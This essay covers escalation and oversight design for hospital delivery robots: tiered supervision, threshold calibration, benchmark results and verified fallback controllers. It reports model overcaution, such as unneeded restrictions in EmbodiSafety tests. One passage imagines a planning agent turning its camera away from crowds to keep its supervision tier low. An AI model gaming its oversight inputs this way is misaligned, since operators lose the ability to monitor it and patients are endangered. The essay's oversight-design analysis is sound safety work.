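The main alternative is to let each signal specify a tier and use the highest:

*r*(*x*) = max(*r*₁(*x*₁), *r*₂(*x*₂), …)

Contact with a patient then leads to Tier 3, however familiar the corridor is. But false alarms add up. If three independent signals each give a false alarm on 1% of trips, about 3% of trips (1 − 0.99³) have at least one false alarm, or roughly 150 of the hospital's 5,000 daily trips. With ten such signals, the figure is nearly 10%. To keep the total at 2%, each of the ten could give a false alarm on only about 0.2% of trips. The total is lower if several signals tend to give false alarms on the same trips.

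Taking the highest tier can also miss a combination of mild readings, such as a slightly strange scene and a slightly raised failure score. The coding scheme in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* handles combinations without weights. A human must approve deployment if the code affects customers directly, or if it affects them indirectly and either involves personal data or is irreversible. The hospital can add similar "and" conditions to its rule. These are easier to explain than a weighted sum because the log shows which two readings caused the call, whereas many different combinations could produce a total of 0.52.

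The better method depends on what a reading means. A fast pulse may mean something is wrong, and a nurse has time to measure it again. Contact between a robot and a patient may already have caused harm, so there is no reason to wait for a second sign. The hospital should therefore take the highest tier and add an "and" condition for its two uncertain scores, novelty and likely failure. It can also use the Belgian recheck for these scores by having the robot slow down at the first high reading and call if the score stays high for one second.

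### Five properties of a sound rule

More danger must never lower the tier. If every reading in *x*′ is at least as dangerous as the same reading in *x*, then *r*(*x*′) must be at least *r*(*x*). The maximum and any sum with positive weights have this property, but a rule learned from records may not. For example, nurses on busy wards might often free stuck robots themselves, so the control room would record few calls from places with many people. A network trained on those records could learn to assign less supervision when more people are nearby.

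The escalation rule must treat a missing reading as the worst value. Baeyens and colleagues scored some missing vital signs as normal, which may be acceptable in an analysis of old records. A robot that did this would treat a corridor as empty whenever its laser scanner was unplugged. The robot can tolerate very short gaps if it assumes that the danger grows during them. Suppose the last reading showed a person 3 m away and the robot is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. If the robot assumes the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the assumed distance shrinks by 2.6 m every second. After 0.7 seconds, that distance is less than the 1.19 m the robot needs to stop, so it brakes.

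The tier must rise at once but fall only after a sustained calm period. A visitor shifting from foot to foot near the edge of a detection zone may cross it several times a minute. Without a calm period, the operator's camera picture would open and close with each crossing. Staying in a stricter tier for another 30 seconds takes a little of the operator's attention, but leaving it too early may mean a patient gets no help. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for software agents, sets a stricter rule for lasting increases in autonomy. An agent has to complete a full evaluation window of consecutive outputs, and a person must then explicitly authorise the change. The windows do not overlap, so no output counts twice. A robot can't wait for such authorisation every time it leaves a crowd, but it should wait for it after a collision.

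Every request needs a deadline and a safe default. According to the Royal College of Physicians, many hospitals had scores before NEWS but had poorly defined how quickly anyone should respond. Its *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets monitoring at least every 12 hours for a score of 0 and at least every hour for a score of 5 or more. The College now expects a clinician to assess a patient with a new score of 5 or 6 within 60 minutes. A robot's deadlines are much shorter, and its default matters more. If the default were to go ahead unless the operator vetoed the movement in time, a robot could drive into a lift beside a patient's bed because the operator was on the telephone.

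Finally, the agent, meaning the software that plans the robot's movements, must not be able to alter the rule or its inputs. A separate software layer like the one Qin and colleagues propose can protect the rule, but the agent may still be able to influence the measurements. For example, an agent trained to deliver on time might learn to turn its camera away from crowds, which would keep the tier low.

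The hospital's novelty and failure scores are especially sensitive to retraining, because both come from the network that plans the robot's path. Retraining that network changes the scores even if nobody intends it to, so the developers have to recheck the thresholds after every update. The bumper, the laser scanner and the connection monitor should send their readings directly to the escalation rule.

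The operator's powers need limits too. The Machinery Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023) requires an autonomous machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives it orders. The supervisor may start or move the machine only while its protective devices are working. An approval from the control room therefore can't cancel an emergency stop, and if a robot's protective bumper is broken, someone has to go to it in person.

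### Whether the action can be undone

The signals so far describe the robot's surroundings and condition, but the rule also needs a signal for what the robot is about to do. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a governance model for software agents, requires human confirmation for every irreversible action, even if the action appears to comply with all the rules. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* is less strict, since irreversibility raises the tier only when the code also affects customers.

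Applied literally, the stricter policy would overwhelm the hospital. Nobody can take back a meal or a tablet once a patient has swallowed it, so thousands of deliveries a day would need confirmation. The solution is to have the nurse who is already there confirm the handover by scanning a staff badge and the patient's wristband. The robot calls the control room only if something does not match.

However, the robot should ask an operator before entering an occupied lift. Once the doors close, it can't move away from the patient until the next floor, and the patient may be unable to object.

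Whether an action can be reversed, like how risky it is, depends on where the robot acts. Someone can close a medicine drawer that opens by mistake in the pharmacy, but if it opens beside a confused patient, the patient may take the medicines before anyone arrives. The rule should classify actions as reversible or irreversible by their intended result, and use the distance and contact signals for accidental collisions. Any movement near a person could in theory cause a permanent injury, so a rule that counted possible accidents would treat every such movement as irreversible and be useless.

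The hospital is better placed than the manufacturer to list the actions that need permission, because it knows which doors are fire doors and which patients use each lift. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work in the same way. Developers build the means for an agent to pause and ask, and the deploying organisation adjusts human intervention to suit each action.

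### Whether the agent may decide when to call

A capable AI model might recognise dangers that nobody included in the rule, which is a reason to let the agent judge for itself when it needs a person. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models make this judgement. Of the benchmark's 1,632 tasks, 1,092 use a single image and 540 use a sequence of two to eight. The images come from AI-generated video because staging real hazards would be unsafe or impractical.

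The model must choose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, proceed with safety constraints, recover from a failure, or hand over to a person. The last two apply only to sequences. In one sequence, a robot fails to open a locked autoclave, a machine that sterilises instruments, even after turning the manual override key. The correct response is to stop trying and call a technician. To be completely correct, the model must also identify the risk and propose a workable next step.

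Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 16 existing models, answering 56.1% of single-image cases and 61.5% of sequences completely correctly. It was often too cautious, restricting 49.2% of the safe cases on single images and 42.1% on sequences. These restrictions include unnecessary questions and constraints as well as calls for a person. At the 42.1% rate, the hospital robots would interrupt or alter about 2,100 of their 4,990 safe trips a day.

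Claude Opus 5.5 was better at recognising when a person was needed. It chose to hand over in 48 of the 53 sequences that required it, but also in 22 of the 99 where the robot could have recovered by itself. It misidentified the risk in ten of the 48 correct handovers, which could mislead an operator who relies on the robot's explanation. *Think Before You Act* recommends that an escalation message contain the intended action, the rule that triggered the call and the agent's reasoning. The hospital should put the measured trigger first and label the reasoning as the robot's estimate.

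Other models made the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-source model, tried to recover by itself in 84.9% of the sequences that needed a person. Cui and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, safety training on about 40,000 examples. The share of sequences in which it wrongly tried to recover instead of calling a person fell from 52.8% to zero, but premature handovers rose from 7.1% to 55.6% of recoverable cases. The share of sequences it answered completely correctly rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, so it did learn something, but the training seems mainly to have made it more cautious when deciding whether to call a person.

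These percentages are rough because the samples are small. The benchmark has only 57 safe sequences, so the 95% confidence interval around the 42.1% runs from about 29% to 56%. For the five missed handovers in 53, the interval is about 3% to 21%. No robot moved in the tests, and the models did not have to answer in time to prevent a collision.

People also disagree about which cases need a human. When three experts relabelled 120 of the sequences, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the study of coding agents, reviewers who judged whether 125 actions were risky reached only 0.52. Clear definitions of the possible responses may explain some of the gap, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

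An agent's confidence is not a good trigger by itself either. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of language-model agents that review medical cases and escalate a case if any one agent flags it. The agents often requested human review when their confidence was high. When it was above 0.90, the system had mostly rated the risk as high or critical, so the agents were confident that the case was dangerous. An agent that called a person only when unsure would not have escalated those cases.

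The robot's self-assessment can still be useful if it is allowed to raise the tier that the external signals require but never to lower it. Baeyens and colleagues likewise recommend that nurses act on a strong suspicion that a patient is deteriorating, whatever the score. A nurse's suspicion is probably much better evidence than a robot's, and too many needless calls would tire the operators. The hospital should therefore keep a separate count of the calls that the robot's self-assessment triggers, and switch them off if they rarely help.

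### The hospital robot's decision table

Each row of the table shows which tier an input requires at different values. The robot uses the highest tier that any row requires, and stays in Tier 0 if no row requires more. If a reading is missing, the robot uses the highest tier in that row. The values are illustrative, and the hospital would have to set the real thresholds from its own data.

| Input | Tier 1: monitored | Tier 2: permission needed | Tier 3: stopped, person on site |
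|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score, high for 1 second | Above 1 | Above 2 | – |
| Failure score, high for 1 second | Above 0.3 | Above 0.6 | – |
| Both scores together | Novelty above 0.8 and failure above 0.2 | – | – |
| People nearby | More than five within 5 m | Someone without a staff badge blocks the robot for 10 seconds | Someone lying on the floor within 5 m |
| Contact force | – | – | Any bumper contact, or 20 N for half a second |
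| Camera and laser scanner | – | Positions of a person differ by more than 0.5 m | – |
| Connection | – | No valid message for 1 second | No valid message for 30 seconds |
| Battery | – | – | Too little charge to reach a bay and wait 30 minutes |
| Progress | – | Less than 2 m in 2 minutes of trying to move | – |
| Bystander's command | – | – | Stop button or spoken "stop" |
| Next action | – | Entering an occupied lift; opening a drawer without a matching badge and wristband | – |
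| Robot's own request | Asks someone to watch | Reports that it cannot continue | – |

The robot moves down one tier after 30 seconds if no row in the table has required its current tier during that time. To leave Tier 3, it also needs a staff member to release it in person. An operator's approval covers one movement and does not lower the tier. Each tier keeps the deadlines and defaults set earlier. The table omits braking for a nearby person because the robot does that automatically in every tier.

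The rule handles most of the earlier test situations sensibly. The wet floor's failure score triggers Tier 2, and the bedside scan keeps the drawer shut if the medicines are for someone else. The foil balloon causes a needless call, but the operator only has to glance at a picture. The rule works less well for plastic sheeting. The first time a robot meets it, the novelty score of 1.4 triggers only Tier 1, which gives the operator ten seconds to open the picture. Even at half speed, the robot travels 5 m in that time, so it may reach the sheet before the operator opens the picture.

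One journey shows how the rows work together. At 14:00, a robot leaves the basement pharmacy with medicines for a patient on the fourth floor. The corridor is empty and both scores are low, so the robot is in Tier 0. A minute later it comes to a stack of new crates, and its novelty score rises to 1.3. The robot slows down and, when the score has stayed high for a second, moves to Tier 1. An operator opens the camera picture after six seconds and lets the robot continue. The robot returns to Tier 0 thirty seconds after the score returns to normal.

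At 14:03, the lift opens with a patient's bed inside. The robot moves to Tier 2, waits clear of the doors and asks to enter. The operator tells it to wait. An empty lift arrives 20 seconds after the first one leaves, but the 30-second calm period has not ended, so the operator has to approve this entry too. Between floors, the connection drops for three seconds. This restarts the calm period, so the operator must also approve the exit. The hospital may find these approvals irritating, but it would do better to improve the wireless signal in the lift than to exempt lifts from the rule. With an exemption, a robot whose connection had failed could drive onto the ward with nobody able to stop it remotely.

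Thirty seconds after the connection returns, the robot drops to Tier 1 and stays there because seven visitors are standing near the nurses' station. Then a child runs out of a doorway and bumps into it. The corridor is familiar and nothing is broken, so the weighted sum would again be 0.35. But the table requires Tier 3 for bumper contact, so the robot brakes and raises the alarm. The operator alerts the ward within eight seconds. A nurse arrives a minute later, finds the child unhurt and releases the robot with a badge.

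The robot is now in Tier 2, so the operator approves its first movement away from the child. At the bedside, the nurse's badge and the patient's wristband match the order, and the drawer opens without another call. The operator has made six decisions during this delivery, three of them about the lift.

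## Setting the thresholds from data

The values in the hospital's decision table are still guesses, but the hospital can replace them with measured ones in two ways. It can weigh the cost of each call against the loss the call prevents, or it can set the highest failure rate it will accept and find the threshold that meets this limit with the fewest calls.

### Weighing a call against a failure

A call costs an amount *c* whether or not the robot needed it. If a trip would fail with probability *p*, the failure would cause a loss *L*, and a person would prevent a share *r* of that loss, then a call saves *p* × *L* × *r* on average. The robot should therefore call when

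*p* > *c* / (*L* × *r*)

Suppose a call costs $2 of an operator's time, a failure costs $10,000 and a person prevents 80% of that loss. The threshold is then a failure probability of 2 / 8,000 = 0.00025, or one failure in 4,000 trips.

At the hospital, this would be far too cautious. Ten trips in 5,000 need a person, which is eight times the threshold, so a robot that used only this average would call on every trip. But most of those ten trips involve problems such as a blocked lift. If a blocked lift costs $20 in delays, its threshold is 2 / 16, or 0.125. The hospital should therefore estimate the probability and the loss separately for each kind of failure, add up the expected savings, and have the robot call when the total exceeds $2.

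The hospital can't use the robot's failure score directly in the formula, because a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of trips with that score fail. To convert scores to probabilities, the hospital can group past trips with similar scores and calculate the fraction of each group that failed. The groups must be large when failures are rare. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a group fails less than once in 4,000 trips takes about 12,000 trips without a failure.

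A person's help is not always useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot to ask only when help was likely to be useful. Its software learned from 134 simulated runs to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after an operator's advice. In training, the robot gained between 6 and 11 points for a call that led to progress, and lost a point for an unanswered call if it then made progress by itself. With the learned policy, the robot explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary calls than with fixed rules such as calling after 12 seconds with almost no movement.

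A hospital should copy this idea with care, because a low *r* raises the formula's threshold. If night staff rarely managed to help, the robot would call them less often and carry on alone. When failure is likely and help is unlikely to work, the robot should stop instead.

### Whether to put a price on injury

*L* is easy to set for a late lunch, but a value for a patient's broken hip is much harder to defend. Many people would object to trading an injury against $2 of staff time at all. The formula also leaves out that the hospital saves the $2 while the patient breaks the hip. Even for someone who accepts the trade, the threshold depends heavily on the dollar value put on the injury. With a loss of $10 million, the threshold falls to one in 4 million, a probability that nobody could estimate for an individual trip.

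However, a hospital that refuses to put a dollar value on a failure still implies one when it sets a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 implies that a failure costs $250, since 2 / (250 × 0.8) = 0.01. A score for comparing robots can also imply a trade-off between accuracy and questions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a household robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. By this measure, a robot that scores 0.6 should ask another question only if the answer would raise its chance of acting correctly by more than 60 percentage points. This may be sensible when the mistake is fetching the wrong cup, but the measure gives every mistake the same weight.

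The alternative is a fixed risk limit. The hospital might decide that its robots may injure at most one person in a million trips, and then minimise calls within that limit. This also implies a price for an injury, but patients and regulators can debate "one injury in a million trips" more easily than a dollar figure buried in the software. A single limit counts a bruise and a broken hip equally, so it would be better to set separate limits for serious and minor injuries, and keep the cost formula for delays and spilled soup.

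### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

The hospital needs a way to find a threshold that meets its risk limit. *Conformal prediction* does this with a *calibration set*, trial cases that developers keep out of the model's training and use to choose the threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to robots that plan with a language model. The paper's system, KnowNo, asks a person for help when more than one action remains plausible at a chosen error rate.

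Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the language model proposes four actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. Because these confidences may be badly wrong, KnowNo checks them against calibration cases in which the correct option is known. Each case's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

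Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the permitted error rate is 10%. KnowNo sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 counts as plausible. Suppose a nurse then tells a hospital robot to take linen to "the nurses' station" on a floor that has two. If the model gives the two stations confidences of 0.48 and 0.41, both are plausible, so the robot asks which one. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the first is plausible, so the robot goes ahead.

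The method works because the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so there is at least an 18 in 20 chance that it falls within the threshold and the correct option is on the list. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a worse model usually leaves more options on the list and leads to more requests for help. On kitchen tasks, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but it requested help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

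The guarantee is only that the list contains the correct option at least 90% of the time over many repetitions, each with a new calibration set and a new case. A robot that relies on a single calibration set may do worse if that set happens to be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 calibration cases and a stricter internal error rate, so that 99% of calibration sets of that size keep the error within the permitted rate. By their formula, a permitted rate of 15% requires an internal rate of about 11%. For plans with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration case by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan.

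The guarantee also assumes that the person picks the correct option whenever it is on the list, and that the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, a mobile robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. A robot arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials. *Physical AI* notes that help works only if people can answer the question and the robot can act on the answer.

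### Certifying a threshold with whole-task trials

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the robot completes the task, so mistakes in carrying out a plan count too. The system, R2-VLA, gives a vision-language-action model four expert demonstrations that resemble the current scene. A small added network predicts how far the model's next movement will differ from an expert's. The robot acts unless the predicted difference is above a threshold *λ*, in which case it asks for the expert's movement and carries that out instead.

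Each request changes where the robot ends up next, so nobody can work out the results at one threshold from those at another. A stricter threshold might even lead to fewer requests, if early help keeps the robot out of trouble. Liu and colleagues therefore test each candidate separately:

1. They fix ten candidate thresholds in advance, spaced evenly around a value from five preliminary runs.
2. At each threshold, they run 200 complete simulated tasks and record the failures and requests.
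3. They calculate how likely it would be to see so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the permitted limit. A threshold passes if this probability is at most 0.5%, which is the total permitted error of 5% divided by the ten candidates.
4. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the fewest requests.

If the calibration tasks are independent and come from the same population as later tasks, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the thresholds that pass has a failure rate above the limit.

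A smaller example shows how demanding the test is. Suppose a hospital permits a 10% failure rate, wants 95% confidence and runs 100 trials at each threshold. At a true failure rate of exactly 10%, the binomial distribution gives these probabilities:

| Failures in 100 trials | Chance of this many or fewer | One candidate (at most 5%) | Ten candidates (at most 0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Pass | Pass |
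| 2 | 0.19% | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 0.78% | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 2.37% | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 5.76% | Fail | Fail |

A single candidate therefore passes with at most 4 failures, while ten candidates may have at most 2 each.

The stricter limit is necessary because each of the ten tests is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If all ten thresholds had true failure rates just above 10% and the hospital allowed 4 failures in each test, the chance that at least one passed would be about 21%, assuming the tests were independent. But the stricter limit also rejects many good thresholds. A threshold with a true failure rate of 4% would pass the single test 63% of the time and the stricter test only 23% of the time.

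The hospital can reduce this problem by testing fewer candidates or running more trials. When Liu and colleagues increased the calibration runs from 50 to 400 with the model π0-FAST, the average share of decisions sent to the expert fell from 55.1% to 45.9%.

### How well R2-VLA met its targets

The table gives R2-VLA's results for three models on the four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. The last column shows the share of decisions for which the robot asked the expert.

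| Model | Tasks | Success without help | Target | Success with help | Decisions sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | Spatial | 58.9% | 65% | 67.1% | 17.0% |
| MiniVLA | Object | 59.1% | 65% | 77.4% | 16.9% |
| MiniVLA | Goal | 60.6% | 65% | 71.0% | 14.4% |
| MiniVLA | Long | 28.5% | 35% | 35.7% | 34.9% |
| π0-FAST | Spatial | 74.5% | 80% | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| π0-FAST | Object | 72.0% | 80% | 78.9% (missed) | 43.2% |
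| π0-FAST | Goal | 70.4% | 80% | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| π0-FAST | Long | 34.2% | 40% | 42.7% | 66.3% |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 67.3% | 75% | 79.3% | 31.8% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 65.8% | 75% | 76.5% | 30.1% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 64.7% | 75% | 78.4% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 31.6% | 40% | 40.2% | 44.6% |

R2-VLA met 11 of its 12 targets. Liu and colleagues suggest that it missed the other because there were too few test runs, which is plausible for a gap of 1.1 points. It is harder to explain why two simpler measures of uncertainty, calibrated the same way, missed 7 of 24 targets, one of them by 7.4 points. A poor measure should lead to more requests without weakening the guarantee.

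Later success rates raise a similar doubt, because they were lower than the rate a threshold needs to pass the test. With 200 calibration runs, ten candidates and a 20% failure limit, a threshold passes only if it has at most 25 failures, a success rate of at least 87.5%. But on the three groups with this limit, π0-FAST later succeeded in only 78.9% to 83.2% of runs. With 50 calibration runs, a threshold needs a success rate of 96% to pass, but later success was still between 79.0% and 84.0%. The test scenes may have been harder than the calibration scenes, which would explain the gap and mean that the conditions for the guarantee failed even within one simulator.

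The timing of requests for help mattered. When the robots asked just as often but at random moments, average success was 6.5 to 8.3 points lower, depending on the model. On the Object tasks, π0-FAST did no better with random help than with none.

But even with well-timed help, π0-FAST relied heavily on the expert. It sent 49% of its decisions to the expert on average, and on the Long tasks it sent two-thirds and still failed more than half the time. No hospital could staff its robots at that rate. Setting a threshold also takes many trials, since testing ten values 200 times each requires 2,000 runs. A failed run harms nobody in a simulator, but testing a lax threshold on a ward would mean letting robots fail among patients.

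### Why the guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar situations

All these guarantees are averages over situations like those in the calibration set. Suppose 99% of a hospital fleet's trips are familiar and never fail, while the other 1% involve something new and always fail. The overall failure rate is 1%, so the fleet meets a 2% limit even though the rule fails on every unfamiliar trip, where escalation matters most. If a new wing opens and unfamiliar trips rise to 5% of the total, the failure rate also rises to 5% and the fleet exceeds the limit.

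In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured the effect of moving to new buildings on simulated agents that follow written directions. They calibrated on whole routes, scoring each by its worst step. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the list of plausible moves contained the correct one at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings that were new to the agents, this share fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

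Average coverage per step still met its targets in the new buildings, but this is a much weaker result than coverage of whole routes. If a list is right at 97% of steps and the steps are independent, it is right throughout a ten-step route only 74% of the time.

Asking for help also complicates calibration. One agent succeeded on 71.2% of routes alone and on 91.1% when it asked for help whenever more than eight moves were plausible. But each answer changed what the agent saw next, so, as Feliren and colleagues point out, a calibration on unassisted routes does not certify the assisted ones. R2-VLA's whole-task trials avoid this problem because they include the expert's help.

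Rajaprakash and colleagues calibrate SAFECAST on altered scenes so that the calibration holds up better under change. This helps with changes that somebody has anticipated, but not with unexpected ones, such as the first appearance of plastic sheeting in the hospital.

A robot can also keep adjusting its threshold during use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) does this with only occasional feedback from an expert, and has the robot request more feedback when the expert's behaviour seems to have changed. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the error rate approaches the target only over a long period, so a robot could make many mistakes in a new wing before the threshold caught up.

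R2-VLA adds the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations, then repeats the whole calibration with new runs. To keep 95% confidence across all rounds, it divides the permitted error among them. With five rounds and ten candidates, each threshold in the 100-trial example could have at most one failure. The new runs must also take place under conditions similar to those the robot will meet next, so this method handles expected changes better than unexpected ones.

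### When the expert is wrong or slow

The guarantees also assume that the expert answers correctly and immediately. In R2-VLA's tests, the "expert" was another trained model that answered at once and had learned from the demonstrations reserved for the evaluation. A hospital operator would take longer to answer and would not have had that preparation.

Designers can allow for human error by measuring it. In image labelling, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses each expert's past mistakes to decide who should receive an uncertain case. A hospital could similarly send questions about medicines to a pharmacist and questions about lifts to the control room. *HARPS* (2021) varied the accuracy of a simulated human helper from 30% to 95%, and separately varied the accuracy the robot assumed. The robot did slightly better when it underestimated the helper's accuracy than when it overestimated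 it.

Delay may cause problems that don't show up in a count of failed tasks. *CARE* (2026), a study of robots that transport objects under human guidance, tested operator delays of up to two seconds. The delays affected final success less than they affected how often the robot stalled or lost track of the operator. For example, a robot delivering lunch on a ward might stall and block a corridor for a minute but still complete the delivery.

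The most direct solution would be to calibrate with real operators working with their usual screens, workload and connection. The guarantee would then account for their mistakes and delays, but only while staffing and working conditions stayed similar.

### Choosing thresholds for the hospital robots

The hospital can test some thresholds on its records instead of on patients, because a threshold has no effect on a trip until the robot first responds to its failure score. Developers can compare recorded scores with ten candidate thresholds and see which would have led to a call in time. To show with 95% confidence that the chosen threshold misses fewer than 1% of the cases that need a person, they need about 530 such cases without a miss, compared with about 300 if they test only one candidate. At ten cases a day, collecting 530 takes 53 days. Developers can't tell from records whether an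 operator's answer would have helped, so the hospital still needs supervised trials to find out.

Serious injuries are too rare for this approach. Showing that robots injure fewer than one person per million trips would take about 3 million trips without an injury, or 600 days. A major software update during that time could make the earlier trips irrelevant. The hospital should therefore keep its fixed response to bumper contact, even if the cost formula would allow a higher threshold.

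The robot should also use the calibrated failure threshold only in scenes that resemble the calibration trips. In unfamiliar scenes, the decision table's separate novelty trigger reduces the robot's reliance on a threshold that nobody has tested there, but it does not restore the guarantee.

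## What the machine does while it waits, and what can be proved about it

Even when the escalation rule works perfectly, a call for help doesn't protect anyone until a person answers. In the illustrative hospital, more than five minutes may pass between an unanswered Tier 2 request and a nurse's arrival. Whether anyone gets hurt in that time depends on the fallback, which is what the machine does while it waits.

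The fallback is also the part engineers can prove the most about, because the software that stops a robot is usually much simpler than the software that plans its trips.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues point out in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that methods for proving how a neural network behaves do not scale to the large networks that drive vehicles. Lui Sha, a member of the same group, pioneered the *Simplex architecture*, which gets round this problem by letting an unproven controller do the normal work while keeping a simple, verified one in reserve. A safety monitor selects which controller moves the machine, and it must switch to the verified one while that controller can still prevent an accident.

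Suppose a heavy linen robot drives towards a parked trolley at 2 m/s, its top speed. Its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to engage, so the total delay is up to 0.2 seconds. The hospital wants a margin of 0.3 m. With speed *v*, braking *a*, delay *T* and margin *m*, the monitor must order braking once the distance falls to

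*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vT* + *m* = 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 m

The proof proceeds from one check to the next. If the trolley is more than 1.7 m away at a check, the network keeps control. The robot covers at most 0.2 m before the next check, so the trolley is still more than 1.5 m away. If the monitor then triggers braking, the robot covers up to 0.2 m before the brakes engage and 1.0 m while they act, so it stops more than 0.3 m from the trolley. The same reasoning applies at every check, whatever the network does in between, so a robot that starts far enough away never hits the trolley.

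Bansal and colleagues prove a general version. It requires a set of states in which the trusted controller always has a safe action that keeps the machine inside the set. The machine must start in that set, and the monitor must never approve an unsafe action. Their design also makes the switch less abrupt. When the network proposes an unsafe movement, the safety layer first sends it the limits so that it can generate another, and takes over only if the second is also unsafe. A hospital robot could then steer around the trolley instead of stopping behind it and calling someone. However, the driving network in their main experiments could not accept such limits, so they tested this part with a different planner. Many vision-language-action models may also be unable to accept them.

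Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the basic design on a small wheeled rover in their laboratory's corridors. A neural network steered, while the trusted side used only a laser scanner. As an obstacle came closer, the trusted side capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 0.1 seconds. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

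The rover is good evidence that the design works in practice, but its safety distances came from trials rather than a proof because the wheels slipped on the floor. The researchers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. A hospital would face the same choice between larger zones and fewer stops wherever two beds have to pass.

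### Correcting each movement

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the network completely. A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. A filter changes each proposed movement as little as possible while making sure that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the machine is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses it.

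For the parked trolley, *h* can be the distance minus the 0.3 m margin. Because *h* falls at the robot's speed, the condition becomes *v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.3). With *γ* = 1 per second, the robot may travel at 2 m/s when it is 2.3 m away, at 1 m/s when it is 1.3 m away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.8 m away. If we ignore delays, the hardest braking this requires is 2 m/s², which the robot can just manage. If the designer doubled *γ*, the robot could keep its speed for longer but would need to brake at 4 m/s², so the guarantee would fail.

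Each method has a drawback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters can cause chattering, where commands switch rapidly back and forth. With Simplex, the network has more freedom when engineers can certify a larger safe region for the trusted controller. If they can certify only half of the true region, the robot stops in many places where it could have carried on.

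A filter's corrections can also push a vision-language-action model away from the behaviour in its demonstrations, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out. The paper collects more varied demonstrations to make the model more robust to such corrections. In the hospital, a filter that steered a robot around a trolley might raise the robot's novelty score and trigger a call. The developers should therefore calibrate the thresholds with the filter switched on.

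A filter must also sometimes let the robot touch things. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a robot arm that puts a barrier around a spot where it has failed twice, but turns the barrier off while grasping or carrying an object. The barrier gives no protection while it is off, so a linen robot that has to dock with a trolley needs a separate docking rule, such as moving so slowly that contact would be harmless.

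### What the 1.7 metres assumes

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct estimate of how well it can brake. If a wet floor halves its deceleration to 1 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the robot needs 2.7 m. If it still waits until the trolley is 1.7 m away, it can hit the trolley at about 1.2 m/s.

It also assumes that nothing new appears. If somebody pushes a bed out of a side room one metre ahead, the robot is already too close to stop in time. The separation distance for people allows for movement towards the robot, but Bansal and colleagues assume that all obstacles stand still. Their guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, which makes it useful on a divided highway, but they describe crossing traffic as an open problem, and people cross a robot's path all day in a hospital corridor.

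The third assumption is that the machine senses correctly. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that standard barrier functions implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings. Engineers can prove part of this assumption for some sensors. Bansal and colleagues, for example, use an earlier result about one method of finding obstacles with a laser scanner. The result guarantees that the method detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software.

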